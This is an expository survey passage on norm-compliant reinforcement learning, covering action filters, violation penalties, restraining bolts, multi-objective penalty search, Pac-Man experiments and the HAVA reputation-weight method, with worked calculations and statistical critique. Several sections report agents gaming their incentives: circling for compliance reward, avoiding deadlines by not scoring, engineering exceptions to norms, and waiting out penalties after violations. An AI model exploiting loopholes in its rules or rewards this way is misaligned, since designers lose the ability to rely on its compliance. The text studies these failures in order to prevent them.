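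A filter that prevents every violation can still leave the agent with a poor plan. Suppose a taxi trained without a filter estimates a return of 10 for turning left at a fork and 8 for turning right. The estimate for turning left depends on cutting in at the next junction. If a filter added after training blocks that, turning left is worth only 3. The taxi still turns left, because its estimates haven't changed, and gets 3 instead of 8.

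Training the agent with the filter switched on would fix this, since the estimate for the left would fall to 3, but the designer would then be less free to change the norms without retraining. After experiments with simple games, Neufeld (2023) concluded in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that filtering actions and punishing violations during training are both effective but flawed, and that they work best together.

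## Punishing violations during training

If an agent loses reward for violations while it trains, its estimates can take the norms into account in advance. This requires a way to detect violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the normative supervisor from the previous section to detect them. During training, the supervisor lets the agent take any action, and the theorem prover then checks whether the norms forbade it.

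### The supervisor as a judge

The supervisor's verdict becomes a second reward function alongside the one for the task:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the norms forbid } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is multi-objective reinforcement learning, because the agent learns a separate estimate for each reward. It can add the estimates, with a weight $w$ on violations, or it can give compliance strict priority by comparing actions on their violations and using the task estimate only to break ties.

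Suppose the taxi at the fork from the previous section would cut in one step after turning left, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The estimated returns, with invented numbers, are:

| Turn | Task | Violations | Total, $w = 1$ | Total, $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then cut in | 10 | −0.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Right | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the weighted sum, the taxi turns right only if $w$ is above about 2.2. With strict priority it always turns right.

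Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty, whether 1 point or 100 per violation, doesn't affect which policies have the fewest violations. This doesn't help much with the weighted sum, where somebody still has to find a large enough $w$.

The first test used a tiny version of Pac-Man with one ghost, and the norms forbade eating it. Both ways of combining the estimates led to the same policy.

| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
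|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| With penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone protected the ghost but made the agent play much worse, presumably because it had learned to rely on eating the ghost. With penalties alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. With both, it won the most games, had the highest average score, and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games.

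This kind of judge is too coarse for fallback duties. Suppose a driver ought to wait, but ought to cross quickly if she doesn't wait. She can take only one action at a time, so crossing quickly and crossing slowly both violate the duty to wait, and each is penalized 1 point. Neufeld suggested scaling the penalty by how much of the normative system an action violates. Neufeld's 2024 follow-up counts violations, but it still runs the theorem prover at every training step and doesn't handle norms about time.

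### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt avoids the theorem prover by using temporal formulas that a program translates into automata before training starts. The formulas are written in a version of linear temporal logic for finite paths, because training episodes end. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

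Suppose a merchant has to visit the market before sunset. After sunset, the merchant's position on the road doesn't show whether it visited the market. The automaton records whether the visit happened, so the bolt adds the automaton's current state to the agent's state. The agent then learns by ordinary Q-learning over these pairs, and receives an extra reward whenever the automaton is in a state where the formula is satisfied.

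Rewarding agents for satisfying a formula works for goals but causes trouble with norms. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that agents rewarded for compliance went round in circles. A rule against cutting wood at a tree has the compliance formula $G(\mathit{tree} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{extract})$, which is true at every step when the merchant isn't cutting wood. The merchant therefore earns the reward for walking about, and earns more the longer the episode lasts.

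Their example starts with the merchant under attack by bandits. It gains 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. If it keeps trying to escape, which never works, the episode ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of $r$ for each compliant step, the returns are:

| Policy | $r = 50$ | $r = 110$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, then deliver ore | 401 | 792 |
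| Fight, then deliver ore and forbidden wood | 436 | 787 |
| Stay with the bandits | 387 | 863 |

With a penalty $r$ of 50 points, the merchant takes the wood, and with a penalty of 110, it stays and gets beaten up. Delivering only ore is better than taking the wood only if $r$ is above 103.1, and better than staying only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no penalty makes it the best of the three options.

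The calculation assumes that the merchant loses one step's reward when it cuts wood. In an automaton without a reset, the formula would stay false after the first violation, so the merchant would lose every later reward too. Any $r$ between about 22 and 60 would then produce the right behaviour in this example. But after cutting one tree, the merchant would have no further reason to spare the others, and a reward above 60 would still keep it with the bandits.

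Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their *normative* restraining bolt describes the violation and attaches a penalty to it, much as Anderson's reduction defined obligation through violation. In the example, delivering ore is worth 75 points, staying with the bandits is worth −10, and taking the wood is worth $143 - 0.656r$, where $r$ is the penalty. Any penalty above 103.1 works, with no upper limit, because staying with the bandits no longer earns anything.

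### Formulas for violations

In these formulas, $p$ is what the norm requires, $q$ is the condition that triggers it and $d$ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Violation specification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $F(q \wedge \neg p)$ | at some point $q$ holds and $p$ doesn't |
| Maintenance | $F(q \wedge (\neg d\; U\, \neg p))$ | after $q$, $p$ fails before the deadline has passed |
| Achievement | $F(q \wedge (\neg p\; U\, d))$ | after $q$, the deadline arrives and $p$ hasn't happened |

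The achievement formula counts a payment as late if the customer pays at the exact moment the deadline $d$ becomes true.

The duty to visit the market before sunset, starting from home, is an achievement obligation:

$$F(\mathit{home} \wedge (\neg\mathit{market}\; U\, \mathit{sundown}))$$

Its automaton needs three states, which can be called "idle", "pending" and "violated". The table traces a merchant that arrives too late, using the penalty of 50 from the 2024 paper.

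| Step | Facts | Automaton | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at home | idle → pending | 0 |
| 1 | on the road | pending | 0 |
| 2 | on the road, sun down | pending → violated → idle | 50 |
| 3 | on the road, sun down | idle | 0 |
| 4 | at the market, sun down | idle | 0 |

If the merchant had reached the market at step 1, the automaton would have returned to "idle" without a penalty.

The jump from "violated" back to "idle" at step 2 is the reset. Without it, the automaton would stay in "violated" and the merchant would lose 50 points at every later step, whatever it did. For a maintenance obligation, the automaton instead returns to the state it was in before the violation, because the obligation still applies. If a car has to stay out of the junction while a van approaches but spends three steps inside it, the car is penalized three times.

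The reset matters for the merchant's fallback duty to hand over its goods when bandits attack, which the temporal formulas in the previous section couldn't handle. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods, and made the merchant keep moving towards the market. It entered the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid, handed over its goods and went around the next area, although the detour meant fewer resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to go around the second area.

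A permission is a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking a norm. To allow driving on at red when an officer waves, the designer adds the formula $F(\mathit{red} \wedge \mathit{wave} \wedge \neg\mathit{stop})$ with a reward equal to the penalty for running the light.

### Penalties from a ranking

The designer had to find penalties such as 5 and 120 by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) instead lets the designer rank the norms and computes the penalties from the ranking. ("MORL" is short for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) The ranking is strict, so the method first keeps the policies with the fewest violations of the highest norm, then keeps those among them with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on, considering the task last.

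The computation has three steps:

1. Find every policy that would be the best one under some combination of penalties.
2. Pick the policy that the ranking favours.
3. Find the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Reaching the market before sunset outranks staying out of danger.

| Policy | Misses the market | Enters danger | Task reward |
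|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Profitable route | 0 | 2 | 80 |

The ranking favours the short route. Let $m$ be the penalty for missing the market and $k$ the penalty for entering danger. The short route beats the profitable one if $30 - k > 80 - 2k$, so $k$ must be above 50. It beats staying near home if $30 - k > -m$, so $m$ must be above $k - 30$, which is a little over 20 when $k$ is just above 50.

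The more important norm thus gets the smaller penalty, because a penalty only has to outweigh the incentive to break its norm. A list of penalties therefore can't be read as a list of priorities. The more important norm also got the smaller penalty in the real test, which had the same two norms. The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger, and the merchant went through the dangerous area it had to cross but avoided the other one.

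The algorithm found values of 2.9 and 67.7 for the fallback duty, so the hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were nearly twice as high as necessary.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the resulting policies minimise violations in the order of the ranking. However, the proof concerns *discounted* violations, so later ones count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two violations at step 20 add up to 0.24, while a single violation at step 5 counts as 0.59. An agent could therefore satisfy the guarantee by breaking a norm twice instead of once, if the two violations come late enough.

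The larger problem is the amount of computation required. Each norm multiplies the total number of states by the number in its automaton, and the number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the total. For the market and danger norms on one small map, the computation took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the tables of estimates with neural networks, which can handle far more states. It uses the standard algorithms DQN, which trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The network receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the current state of each norm's automaton.

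Their maze has two ghosts and two power pellets. Besides the ban on eating ghosts, they used a contradictory "hungry" norm, which obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100 and has higher priority. A fallback duty requires him to stop for one move after eating a ghost. Each row gives the average for 20 separately trained policies that played 10,000 games each.

| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | "Hungry" norm violated | Games won | Score |
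|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1498 |
| Ban | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Ban | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Ban and "hungry" | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Ban and "hungry" | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Ban, "hungry" and pause | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
| Ban, "hungry" and pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1030 |

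Under the ban, the agents ate almost no ghosts. Two rival methods, which plan with answer set programming, had left 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. The scores fell by more than 600 points, but this is little reason to doubt the method, because a ghost is worth 200 points and giving up 3.7 of them loses 740. DQN's score fell by less than 740, probably because the agents won more often.

When the two norms conflicted, PPO followed the ranking almost exactly. It ate about one ghost per game, the minimum that satisfies the "hungry" norm, and violated that norm in only 4% of games.

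DQN's agents violated the duty to eat a ghost in 41% of games and ate one in at most 9%, so in about half of all games they did neither. That is possible only if the score never reached 100, so that the deadline never arrived. These agents were avoiding the penalty for missing the deadline by hardly scoring or by losing early. An agent that controls the deadline of an achievement obligation can therefore escape the penalty with a trick much like the merchant's stay with the bandits.

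The comparison is also a little unfair to DQN, since Neufeld and colleagues had tuned the penalties for this pair of norms with PPO. DQN did much better once they added the third norm, which suggests that it could handle the conflict itself.

Agents can follow an exception only if they can perceive when it applies. When a permission allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game and PPO only 0.73, probably because the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. Neufeld had found the same problem in 2022 with an agent whose features only counted nearby ghosts. The agent kept sparing the blue ghost after getting permission to eat it. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game.

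DQN also learned the ban on eating ghosts from images of the screen, and ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game. It did not learn a good policy from images when the norms conflicted. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives long after the missed chance, and the agent has trouble connecting the two.

### The parked car

If a driverless car's norm against collisions has strict priority over its task, the car will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying there carries none. Neufeld and colleagues raise this objection to the strict rankings of the 2025 method.

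Neufeld had already seen something very similar in a 2022 experiment. With strict priority in a larger Pac-Man maze, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he couldn't eat a ghost.

The 2026 paper replaces the strict ranking with a score for policies:

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \left(1 - \frac{\text{average violations of norm } i}{\text{most possible violations}}\right)$$

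Here $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The number $b$ determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. A very large $b$ restores the strict ranking.

Suppose the car gets 0.9 of the highest possible reward by driving and none by staying parked, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision. With a single norm of rank 1, parking scores $b$ and driving scores $0.9 + 0.9999b$. Driving scores higher if $b$ is below 9,000.

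Neufeld and colleagues set $b$ at 10. An optimisation program proposes a set of penalties, trains five policies with them, calculates $\zeta$ and uses the result to choose the next proposal. It repeats this 100 times. The search needs far less memory than the 2025 method but takes a lot of time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so searching for penalties for one set of norms can use around 2,500 core-hours.

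They also checked what a $b$ large enough to enforce the strict ranking would have done in the test with the "hungry" norm and the permission to eat blue ghosts. Violations of the "hungry" norm would have fallen only slightly, while Pac-Man would have eaten many more orange ghosts.

Any policy that lets the car drive carries some risk of a collision, so a designer who wants the car to drive has already accepted a trade-off. It seems better to state this trade-off as a number, $\zeta$, that other people can object to. Somebody who holds, as Alcaraz does, that obligations are not negotiable will dislike $\zeta$ because it weighs every violation against reward. But Alcaraz himself mentions a compromise for uncertain environments, in which the agent keeps all actions within a set margin of the best one before moving on to the next priority.

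### Creating the exception

A tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If it waits at a stop until it is late, it picks up more passengers and may then speed to the next stop without violating the norm. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent brings about the exception that frees it from a norm and then does what the norm was meant to prevent. Similarly, some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

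It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function and fails at the real task. Here, though, the tram does its task well and exploits a loophole in the norms.

Penalties for violations can't stop this, because a tram that speeds when it is late commits no violation. Normative restraining bolts can't stop it either, because the refund for an exception doesn't depend on how the exception came about. Alcaraz therefore has the agent learn separate estimates of whether it complies with a norm, whether an exception has cancelled the norm, and whether it violates the norm, which means not complying when no exception applies.

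He considers an agent responsible for the exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. A tram that runs slower than it needs to is responsible for being late, but one stuck behind a broken-down lorry isn't.

Even so, an agent can have a legitimate reason to cause an exception, as when a tram runs late because it waited for a large crowd at a busy stop. In Alcaraz's definition, an agent may use an exception if an outside event caused it and no compliant route to the goal exists. It may also use an exception that it caused itself while properly pursuing another goal, if it couldn't have reached that other goal otherwise. As printed, the definition requires both conditions, but his test cases make sense only if one is enough.

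He proposes three remedies. Each is a strict order of priorities:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself cancelled, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. It prefers to reach more goals, and then to comply even with norms that somebody else cancelled.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses an agent that cancelled a norm on the way to another legitimate goal.

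Alcaraz tested them on six small deterministic cases, alongside an agent that maximises only reward. The table shows which agents behaved as he thinks they should.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked road with no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A blocked road with a detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
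| A household may buy from the national grid only if it runs short | don't run short on purpose | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The household runs short because it shares energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram could wait in order to be late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram waits for a crowd at a busy stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

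Lex drives on the pavement even when there is a detour, because it didn't cause the blockage and so treats the norm as no longer applying. Only Lex-O gets all six cases right, though its advantage over Lex-C depends on the case of the household that shares its energy. Alcaraz accepts that people may judge that case differently and recommends Lex-C to those who do.

The cases show that the definitions work as he intended, but he built the cases to tell the remedies apart, and each has only a handful of states. A designer also has to label the states in which the agent reaches a goal. On real streets, the test for responsibility looks too strict. Holding the doors for a passenger in a wheelchair makes a tram slightly more likely to be late, so the tram would count as responsible for the delay. Learned estimates are also never exact, so a tiny error could make almost any action look worse than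 some alternative.

Several agents could also work together to avoid norms. For example, one taxi could block the road so that another is allowed to drive on the pavement. None of the three remedies would stop the second taxi from taking advantage of the blockage, because it did not cause it.

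## Reputation as a weight on an agent's reward

Most methods in the previous section need penalties of the right size. According to *ME*, a paper on building ethical values into learning agents, programmers commonly set and tune reward values by hand. HAVA (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment), which Varys and colleagues presented at a conference in Detroit in May 2025, scales the task reward by a reputation weight instead of using a separate penalty. The weight is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects the agent's recent compliance.

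### Written rules and learned norms

HAVA handles written rules and learned norms separately. The written rules, $RB$ (for "rule-based"), cover safety and the law. For each state $s$, they give a set $RB(s)$ of permitted actions. If the agent chooses any other action, the program executes a permitted one, as a post-shield does. The learned norms, $DD$ (for "data-driven"), come from a model trained on recorded behaviour. For each state, the model gives a set $DD(s)$ of actions that fit what people do in that state. The agent may choose an action outside $DD(s)$, but doing so lowers the weight on its reward.

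Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the model predicts that drivers in this position would choose a speed between 38 and 43. If the car chooses 60, the program makes it drive at 50. If it chooses 48, it drives at 48 and its weight falls.

This division in HAVA addresses the objection that data don't show how serious a norm is. People write down the norms they decide are mandatory, and the agent learns the rest. The two parts can also use different techniques, such as a logic for the traffic code and a neural network for driving style. Varys and colleagues say that earlier hybrid methods needed both kinds of norm in the same framework.

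HAVA has only two levels of severity and doesn't rank the written rules against one another, so someone has to resolve conflicts between them beforehand. If one rule requires the car to stop and another requires it to drive on, $RB(s)$ may be empty, leaving the program with no permitted action.

### From an action to a weight

After each choice, the program measures the distance $d$ between the chosen action and the nearest acceptable one. It converts this distance into an alignment score, using a tolerance $\tau$:

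$$al(\tau, d) = \max\left\{\frac{\tau - d}{\tau},\, 0\right\}$$

In the junction experiment, $\tau$ is 1 km/h. A speed 0.4 km/h outside the acceptable range scores 0.6, and a speed 1 km/h or more outside it scores 0, so errors of 1 km/h and 30 km/h get the same score.

The program calculates one score for the written rules and another for the learned norms, and keeps the lower of the two as $\delta_t$. Trying to break a written rule therefore costs the agent weight even though the program blocks the attempt. The new weight is

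$$w_{t+1} = \min\{\,w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\,\}$$

A violation can pull the weight down at once, but compliance restores it only gradually. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the speed of recovery. With $\alpha = 10$, an agent that starts at 0 and then complies has these weights:

| Compliant steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 1 |

Varys and colleagues print 0.141 for the third step. This appears to be an error, since their formula and the reward they use later both give 0.134.

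With $\alpha = 0.1$, recovery from 0 takes 45 steps, and more than half of it comes in the last six. The weight is only 0.07 after 22 steps and 0.48 after 39. An agent whose weight falls to 0.6 returns to 1 in four steps. Varys and colleagues describe this pattern as a metaphor for forgiveness, in which a serious offence takes much longer to forgive than a slight one. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the agent would recover after 1,000 compliant steps, because the constant 0.001 is added at each step.

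### What the weight does to rewards

The program applies the new weight to the task reward $r_t$ with a different formula for gains and losses:

$$R = \begin{cases} w_{t+1}\, r_t & \text{if } r_t \geq 0 \\ (2 - w_{t+1})\, r_t & \text{if } r_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

A weight of 1 leaves the reward unchanged. At 0.5, a gain of 10 becomes 5 and a loss of 1 becomes 1.5. At 0, the agent gains nothing and its losses double. In LR2, the method in which neighbours rate each other, a bad reputation made losses smaller. The separate formula for losses avoids this problem.

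An agent that always complies keeps a weight of 1, so its return doesn't depend on $\alpha$. A designer can therefore lower $\alpha$ until compliance yields a higher return than violation. Normative restraining bolts have the same advantage, since any penalty above the minimum works. In practice, this advantage holds only if the agent *can* comply all the time. With a very low $\alpha$, one unavoidable violation would remove most of the reward for the rest of a journey.

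### A shortcut across the lawn

Varys and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid of 49 squares, nine of which are lawn. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The written rules forbid leaving the grid. The social norm, which is assumed rather than learned, is to keep off the lawn. A move onto the lawn sets the weight to 0.

They compare three fixed paths. The red path crosses the lawn on its first two moves, makes three moves off it and enters the goal on the sixth. With $\alpha = 10$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, its return is

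$$-2 - 2\gamma - 1.999\gamma^2 - 1.988\gamma^3 - 1.866\gamma^4 + 100\gamma^5 \approx 85.4$$

The weight has just recovered when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent collects all 100 points. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight at the goal is only 0.26, and the return drops to 15.4.

The yellow path also crosses the lawn but violates the norm less, and the green path avoids the lawn. The table lists the published returns for the yellow path and returns recalculated from the formulas for the red and green paths.

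| $\alpha$ | Steps to recover | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 85.4 | 76 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.4 | 75 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.3 | 75 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 7 | −6.0 | 73 | 66.9 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7.1 | 73 | 66.9 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8.0 | 27 | 66.9 |
| 1 | 10 | −8.4 | 6 | 66.9 |

The recalculated red returns differ from the published ones by at most about 1 point (the paper has 86 in the first row and −5 in the fourth), and the order of the paths stays the same. As $\alpha$ falls, the best path changes from red to yellow, then green. Varys and colleagues conclude that the green path is always optimal on this grid when $\alpha$ is 1.2 or less, and that a designer who has found such a value can stop searching.

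### Waiting for forgiveness

Comparing three paths doesn't establish that conclusion, because an agent can also cross the lawn and then wait. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ and a layout in which the agent can move back and forth outside the lawn before it enters the goal. There should be room for this, because the red path's rewards imply three moves off the lawn just before the goal.

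When $\alpha = 1$, recovery needs ten compliant steps. The agent follows the red path across the lawn, makes six extra moves back and forth, and enters the goal at $t = 11$ instead of $t = 5$. Its weight is then back to exactly 1.

| | Red path | Red path with a wait | Green path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached at | $t = 5$ | $t = 11$ | $t = 18$ |
| Weight at the goal | 0.015 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted reward at the goal | 1.4 | 89.5 | 83.5 |
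| Discounted cost of moving | −9.8 | −19.9 | −16.5 |
| Return | −8.4 | 69.6 | 66.9 |

So the agent does best by walking across the grass, pacing up and down until its weight recovers, and then going in. It could learn this because HAVA adds the weight to the state that the agent observes.

The margin is small, and the published return for the green path may be wrong. It corresponds to 19 moves, while the red path takes six. On a grid, the routes between any two squares are either all even or all odd in length, so one of the counts must be wrong. If the red path's count is right, the green path takes 18 moves, for a return of 68.6, or 20, for a return of 65.2, and waiting still has a higher return than either.

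At $\alpha = 0.9$ the best such wait earns 65.6, less than the published return for the green path. Varys and colleagues suggest a better safeguard in the paper's discussion section, which is to make recovery take about as long as the compliant route when rewards are rare. An agent that waited that long would reach the goal no sooner than a compliant one and would have lost more reward on each move. But a designer who followed the earlier advice to stop at the first $\alpha$ that favours the green path would have chosen 1.2, where recovery takes nine steps.

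### Violations that cost almost nothing

Under the update rule, some violations reduce the agent's reward very little. If the weight is already 0, it can't fall further, so another violation only delays recovery. Suppose rewards arrive evenly during a drive and $\alpha = 0.1$. One step of serious violation then reduces the total by about 37 steps' worth of reward, and ten such steps in a row reduce it by about 46, or less than 5 each. An agent that has to break a norm once therefore has little reason to stop right away, whereas a fixed penalty for each violation would count all ten in full.

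A mild violation may have no effect on an agent's weight. If the weight is 0.1 and the agent complies, the weight rises to about 0.11. If the agent instead deviates by 0.4 km/h, its alignment score is 0.6, but the formula takes the smaller number, so the weight still rises to about 0.11. Deviations of this size affect only agents with a good record.

A third gap is that a violation has no immediate effect on the agent's reward when the task reward is zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. A delivery robot that earns points only when it hands over a parcel could push past pedestrians early in the trip, behave well for the last 45 steps, and lose no reward. In the lawn example, the penalty of 1 point per move prevents this, but that penalty has nothing to do with the norm. If a designer removed it, walking on the grass would no longer reduce the agent's reward immediately.

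The formula can also reduce an agent's reward for obeying the law. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and everyone in the recordings drives at 52 to 56. If a car chooses 50, its weight falls to 0 because 50 is 2 km/h outside the learned range. If it chooses 52, the program makes it drive at 50, and its weight still falls to 0 because 52 is 2 km/h over the limit. No choice of speed keeps the weight up. Varys and colleagues intend the learned norms to yield in such a conflict, and they do yield in how the car drives, but the agent still loses reward. It would then have a reason to avoid that road, and little reason to observe other learned norms while on it.

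### The junction experiment

The main experiment recreates the first section's junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. A crossing takes about 22 seconds, during which the car chooses about 220 times from 11 actions: five that accelerate, five that brake and one that holds the speed. Every two metres it earns 10 points plus the average of its last three speeds, and at all other steps it loses 1 point. It learns by deep Q-learning with some standard improvements.

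The written rules are the speed limit and SUMO's Krauss model, which lets a vehicle go as fast as it can without causing an accident. If the car chooses a dangerous speed, the simulator uses the closest safe speed instead. For the learned norms, Varys and colleagues trained a model on simulated drivers to predict the lowest and highest acceptable speed at each moment.

They then compared HAVA with a version that had only the written rules and another that had only the learned norms.

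| Driver | Typical finish (step) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers | 217–225 | wait for the other vehicle, sometimes speed |
| HAVA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | about 225 | waits, accelerates smoothly |
| HAVA, $\alpha = 0.5$ or 10 | about 200 | crosses faster than the drivers |
| Written rules only | 150 | accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | accelerates smoothly, speeds, doesn't wait |

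The car that had only written rules broke none of them. It raced to the junction and got across before it had to stop. SUMO counts this as safe, but passengers would hate it. This is good evidence that the written rules in the experiment didn't cover everything that mattered.

The version with only learned norms drove through the junction when it should have waited. In this test the simulator enforced no safety rules, and crash detection was off. Varys and colleagues attribute this to the car being unable to tell a mandatory norm from an optional one. But the drivers in the training data stopped at the junction, so the learned norms presumably included waiting, and the drop in the reputation weight wasn't enough to make the car comply. In HAVA the simulator forces the car to give way. The weight affected the style of driving, and its effect depended heavily on $\alpha$. Only the lowest of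 the three values made the car cross as slowly as the simulated drivers.

The "human" drivers in the paper's comparison were also simulated with the Krauss model, using various maximum speeds and accelerations that the researchers chose. So the same model generated the behaviour to imitate and filtered HAVA's actions. The version with only written rules shows that the filter alone didn't produce the resemblance. But the experiment tests whether HAVA can recover a driving style programmed into a simulator, not whether it can learn the unwritten norms of real drivers, who flash their lights, wave one another through and misjudge distances.

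### What a p-value of 0.42 can show

Varys and colleagues used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to support the claim that HAVA drives like a human. The test checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. For every value, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and the largest gap is the test statistic. A small p-value means that a gap that large would be unlikely if the distributions were the same.

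Comparing the simulated drivers with HAVA gave a p-value of 0.42, while comparing them with the other two versions gave values below $10^{-238}$. Varys and colleagues write that the test "proves" HAVA's policy is statistically indistinguishable from the human trajectories.

A p-value of 0.42 doesn't mean that the two behaviours are the same, or that there is a 42% chance they are. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but not for it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* adds that a real difference can also give a non-significant result when there are few subjects or the data vary a lot.

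This matters more here than in most papers because the test is part of HAVA's definition of success. Where the written rules and the learned norms overlap, a policy counts as "value aligned" if a comparison of its trajectories with the recorded ones gives a p-value above 0.05. Suppose three crossings by the rules-only car all finish near step 150, and three by simulated drivers all finish near step 220. The samples don't overlap, yet the exact p-value is 0.10, so the aggressive rules-only car would pass on this evidence. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of replication studies in *Replication of null results*, noting that small enough samples can virtually always produce this kind of "success".

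The actual test probably had the opposite problem. Varys and colleagues used ten policies from the end of training and don't say which quantity they compared. If each policy had contributed one number and the comparison group had been the same size, the lowest possible p-value would have been about $10^{-5}$. Values near $10^{-239}$ suggest that they pooled speeds from thousands of individual time steps. But a car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so these observations are not independent, and treating them as if they were usually makes p-values too small. *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, a paper from climate research, deals with this problem for the same test. Pooling would also discard the order of events, so a car that drove at all the right speeds but at the wrong moments would pass perfectly.

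A test on thousands of time steps easily detects small differences, so its failure to find one is some evidence that HAVA matches the drivers. *Comparison of two distributions*, a textbook chapter, notes that this test is less powerful than two of its rivals, but the test still clearly distinguished the other two versions from the drivers. The measured deviations are more informative than the p-value. HAVA's car departed from the simulated drivers' speeds by a median of 0 and a mean of 0.8 km/h.

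An equivalence test would address the claim directly. In the version Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*, the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size in either direction. At the junction, the researcher might decide that a difference of five steps (half a second) doesn't matter. HAVA's average of about 225 steps is at the slow end of the drivers' range and four steps above its midpoint, so it might or might not pass.

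### One number as a memory

A restraining bolt has a separate automaton for each norm, so a designer can attach a penalty to the moment when the merchant misses the market. HAVA's weight records how badly and how recently the agent deviated, but not from which norm, so it doesn't show whether a car braked roughly or tried to enter the junction ahead of a van. HAVA's sets of acceptable actions also depend only on the current state, so that state needs extra memory to represent a duty with a deadline.

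In return, HAVA adds only one number to the state, however many norms there are, while each automaton multiplies the number of states.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses the more demanding kind of memory, giving each norm a temporal formula, an automaton and a weight for its importance. At any step the agent may suspend a norm, which freezes the norm's automaton and incurs a penalty equal to its weight. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot has a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. When it finds broken glass, vacuuming it up damages the robot and incurs a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, because a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in, so the robot cleans it up. HAVA cannot express that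 one norm matters 200 times as much as another. However, Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires someone to choose the weights, the robot must know all the transition probabilities, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

Kasenberg and Scheutz also set three requirements for an agent's representation of norms. The representation should depend on context, because not every norm applies everywhere. It should be communicable, because an agent that has to justify itself needs to refer to the norm. And it should be learnable, potentially from a single instruction in ordinary language, because nobody can supply all the norms in advance. They infer from these requirements that norms have to be explicit.

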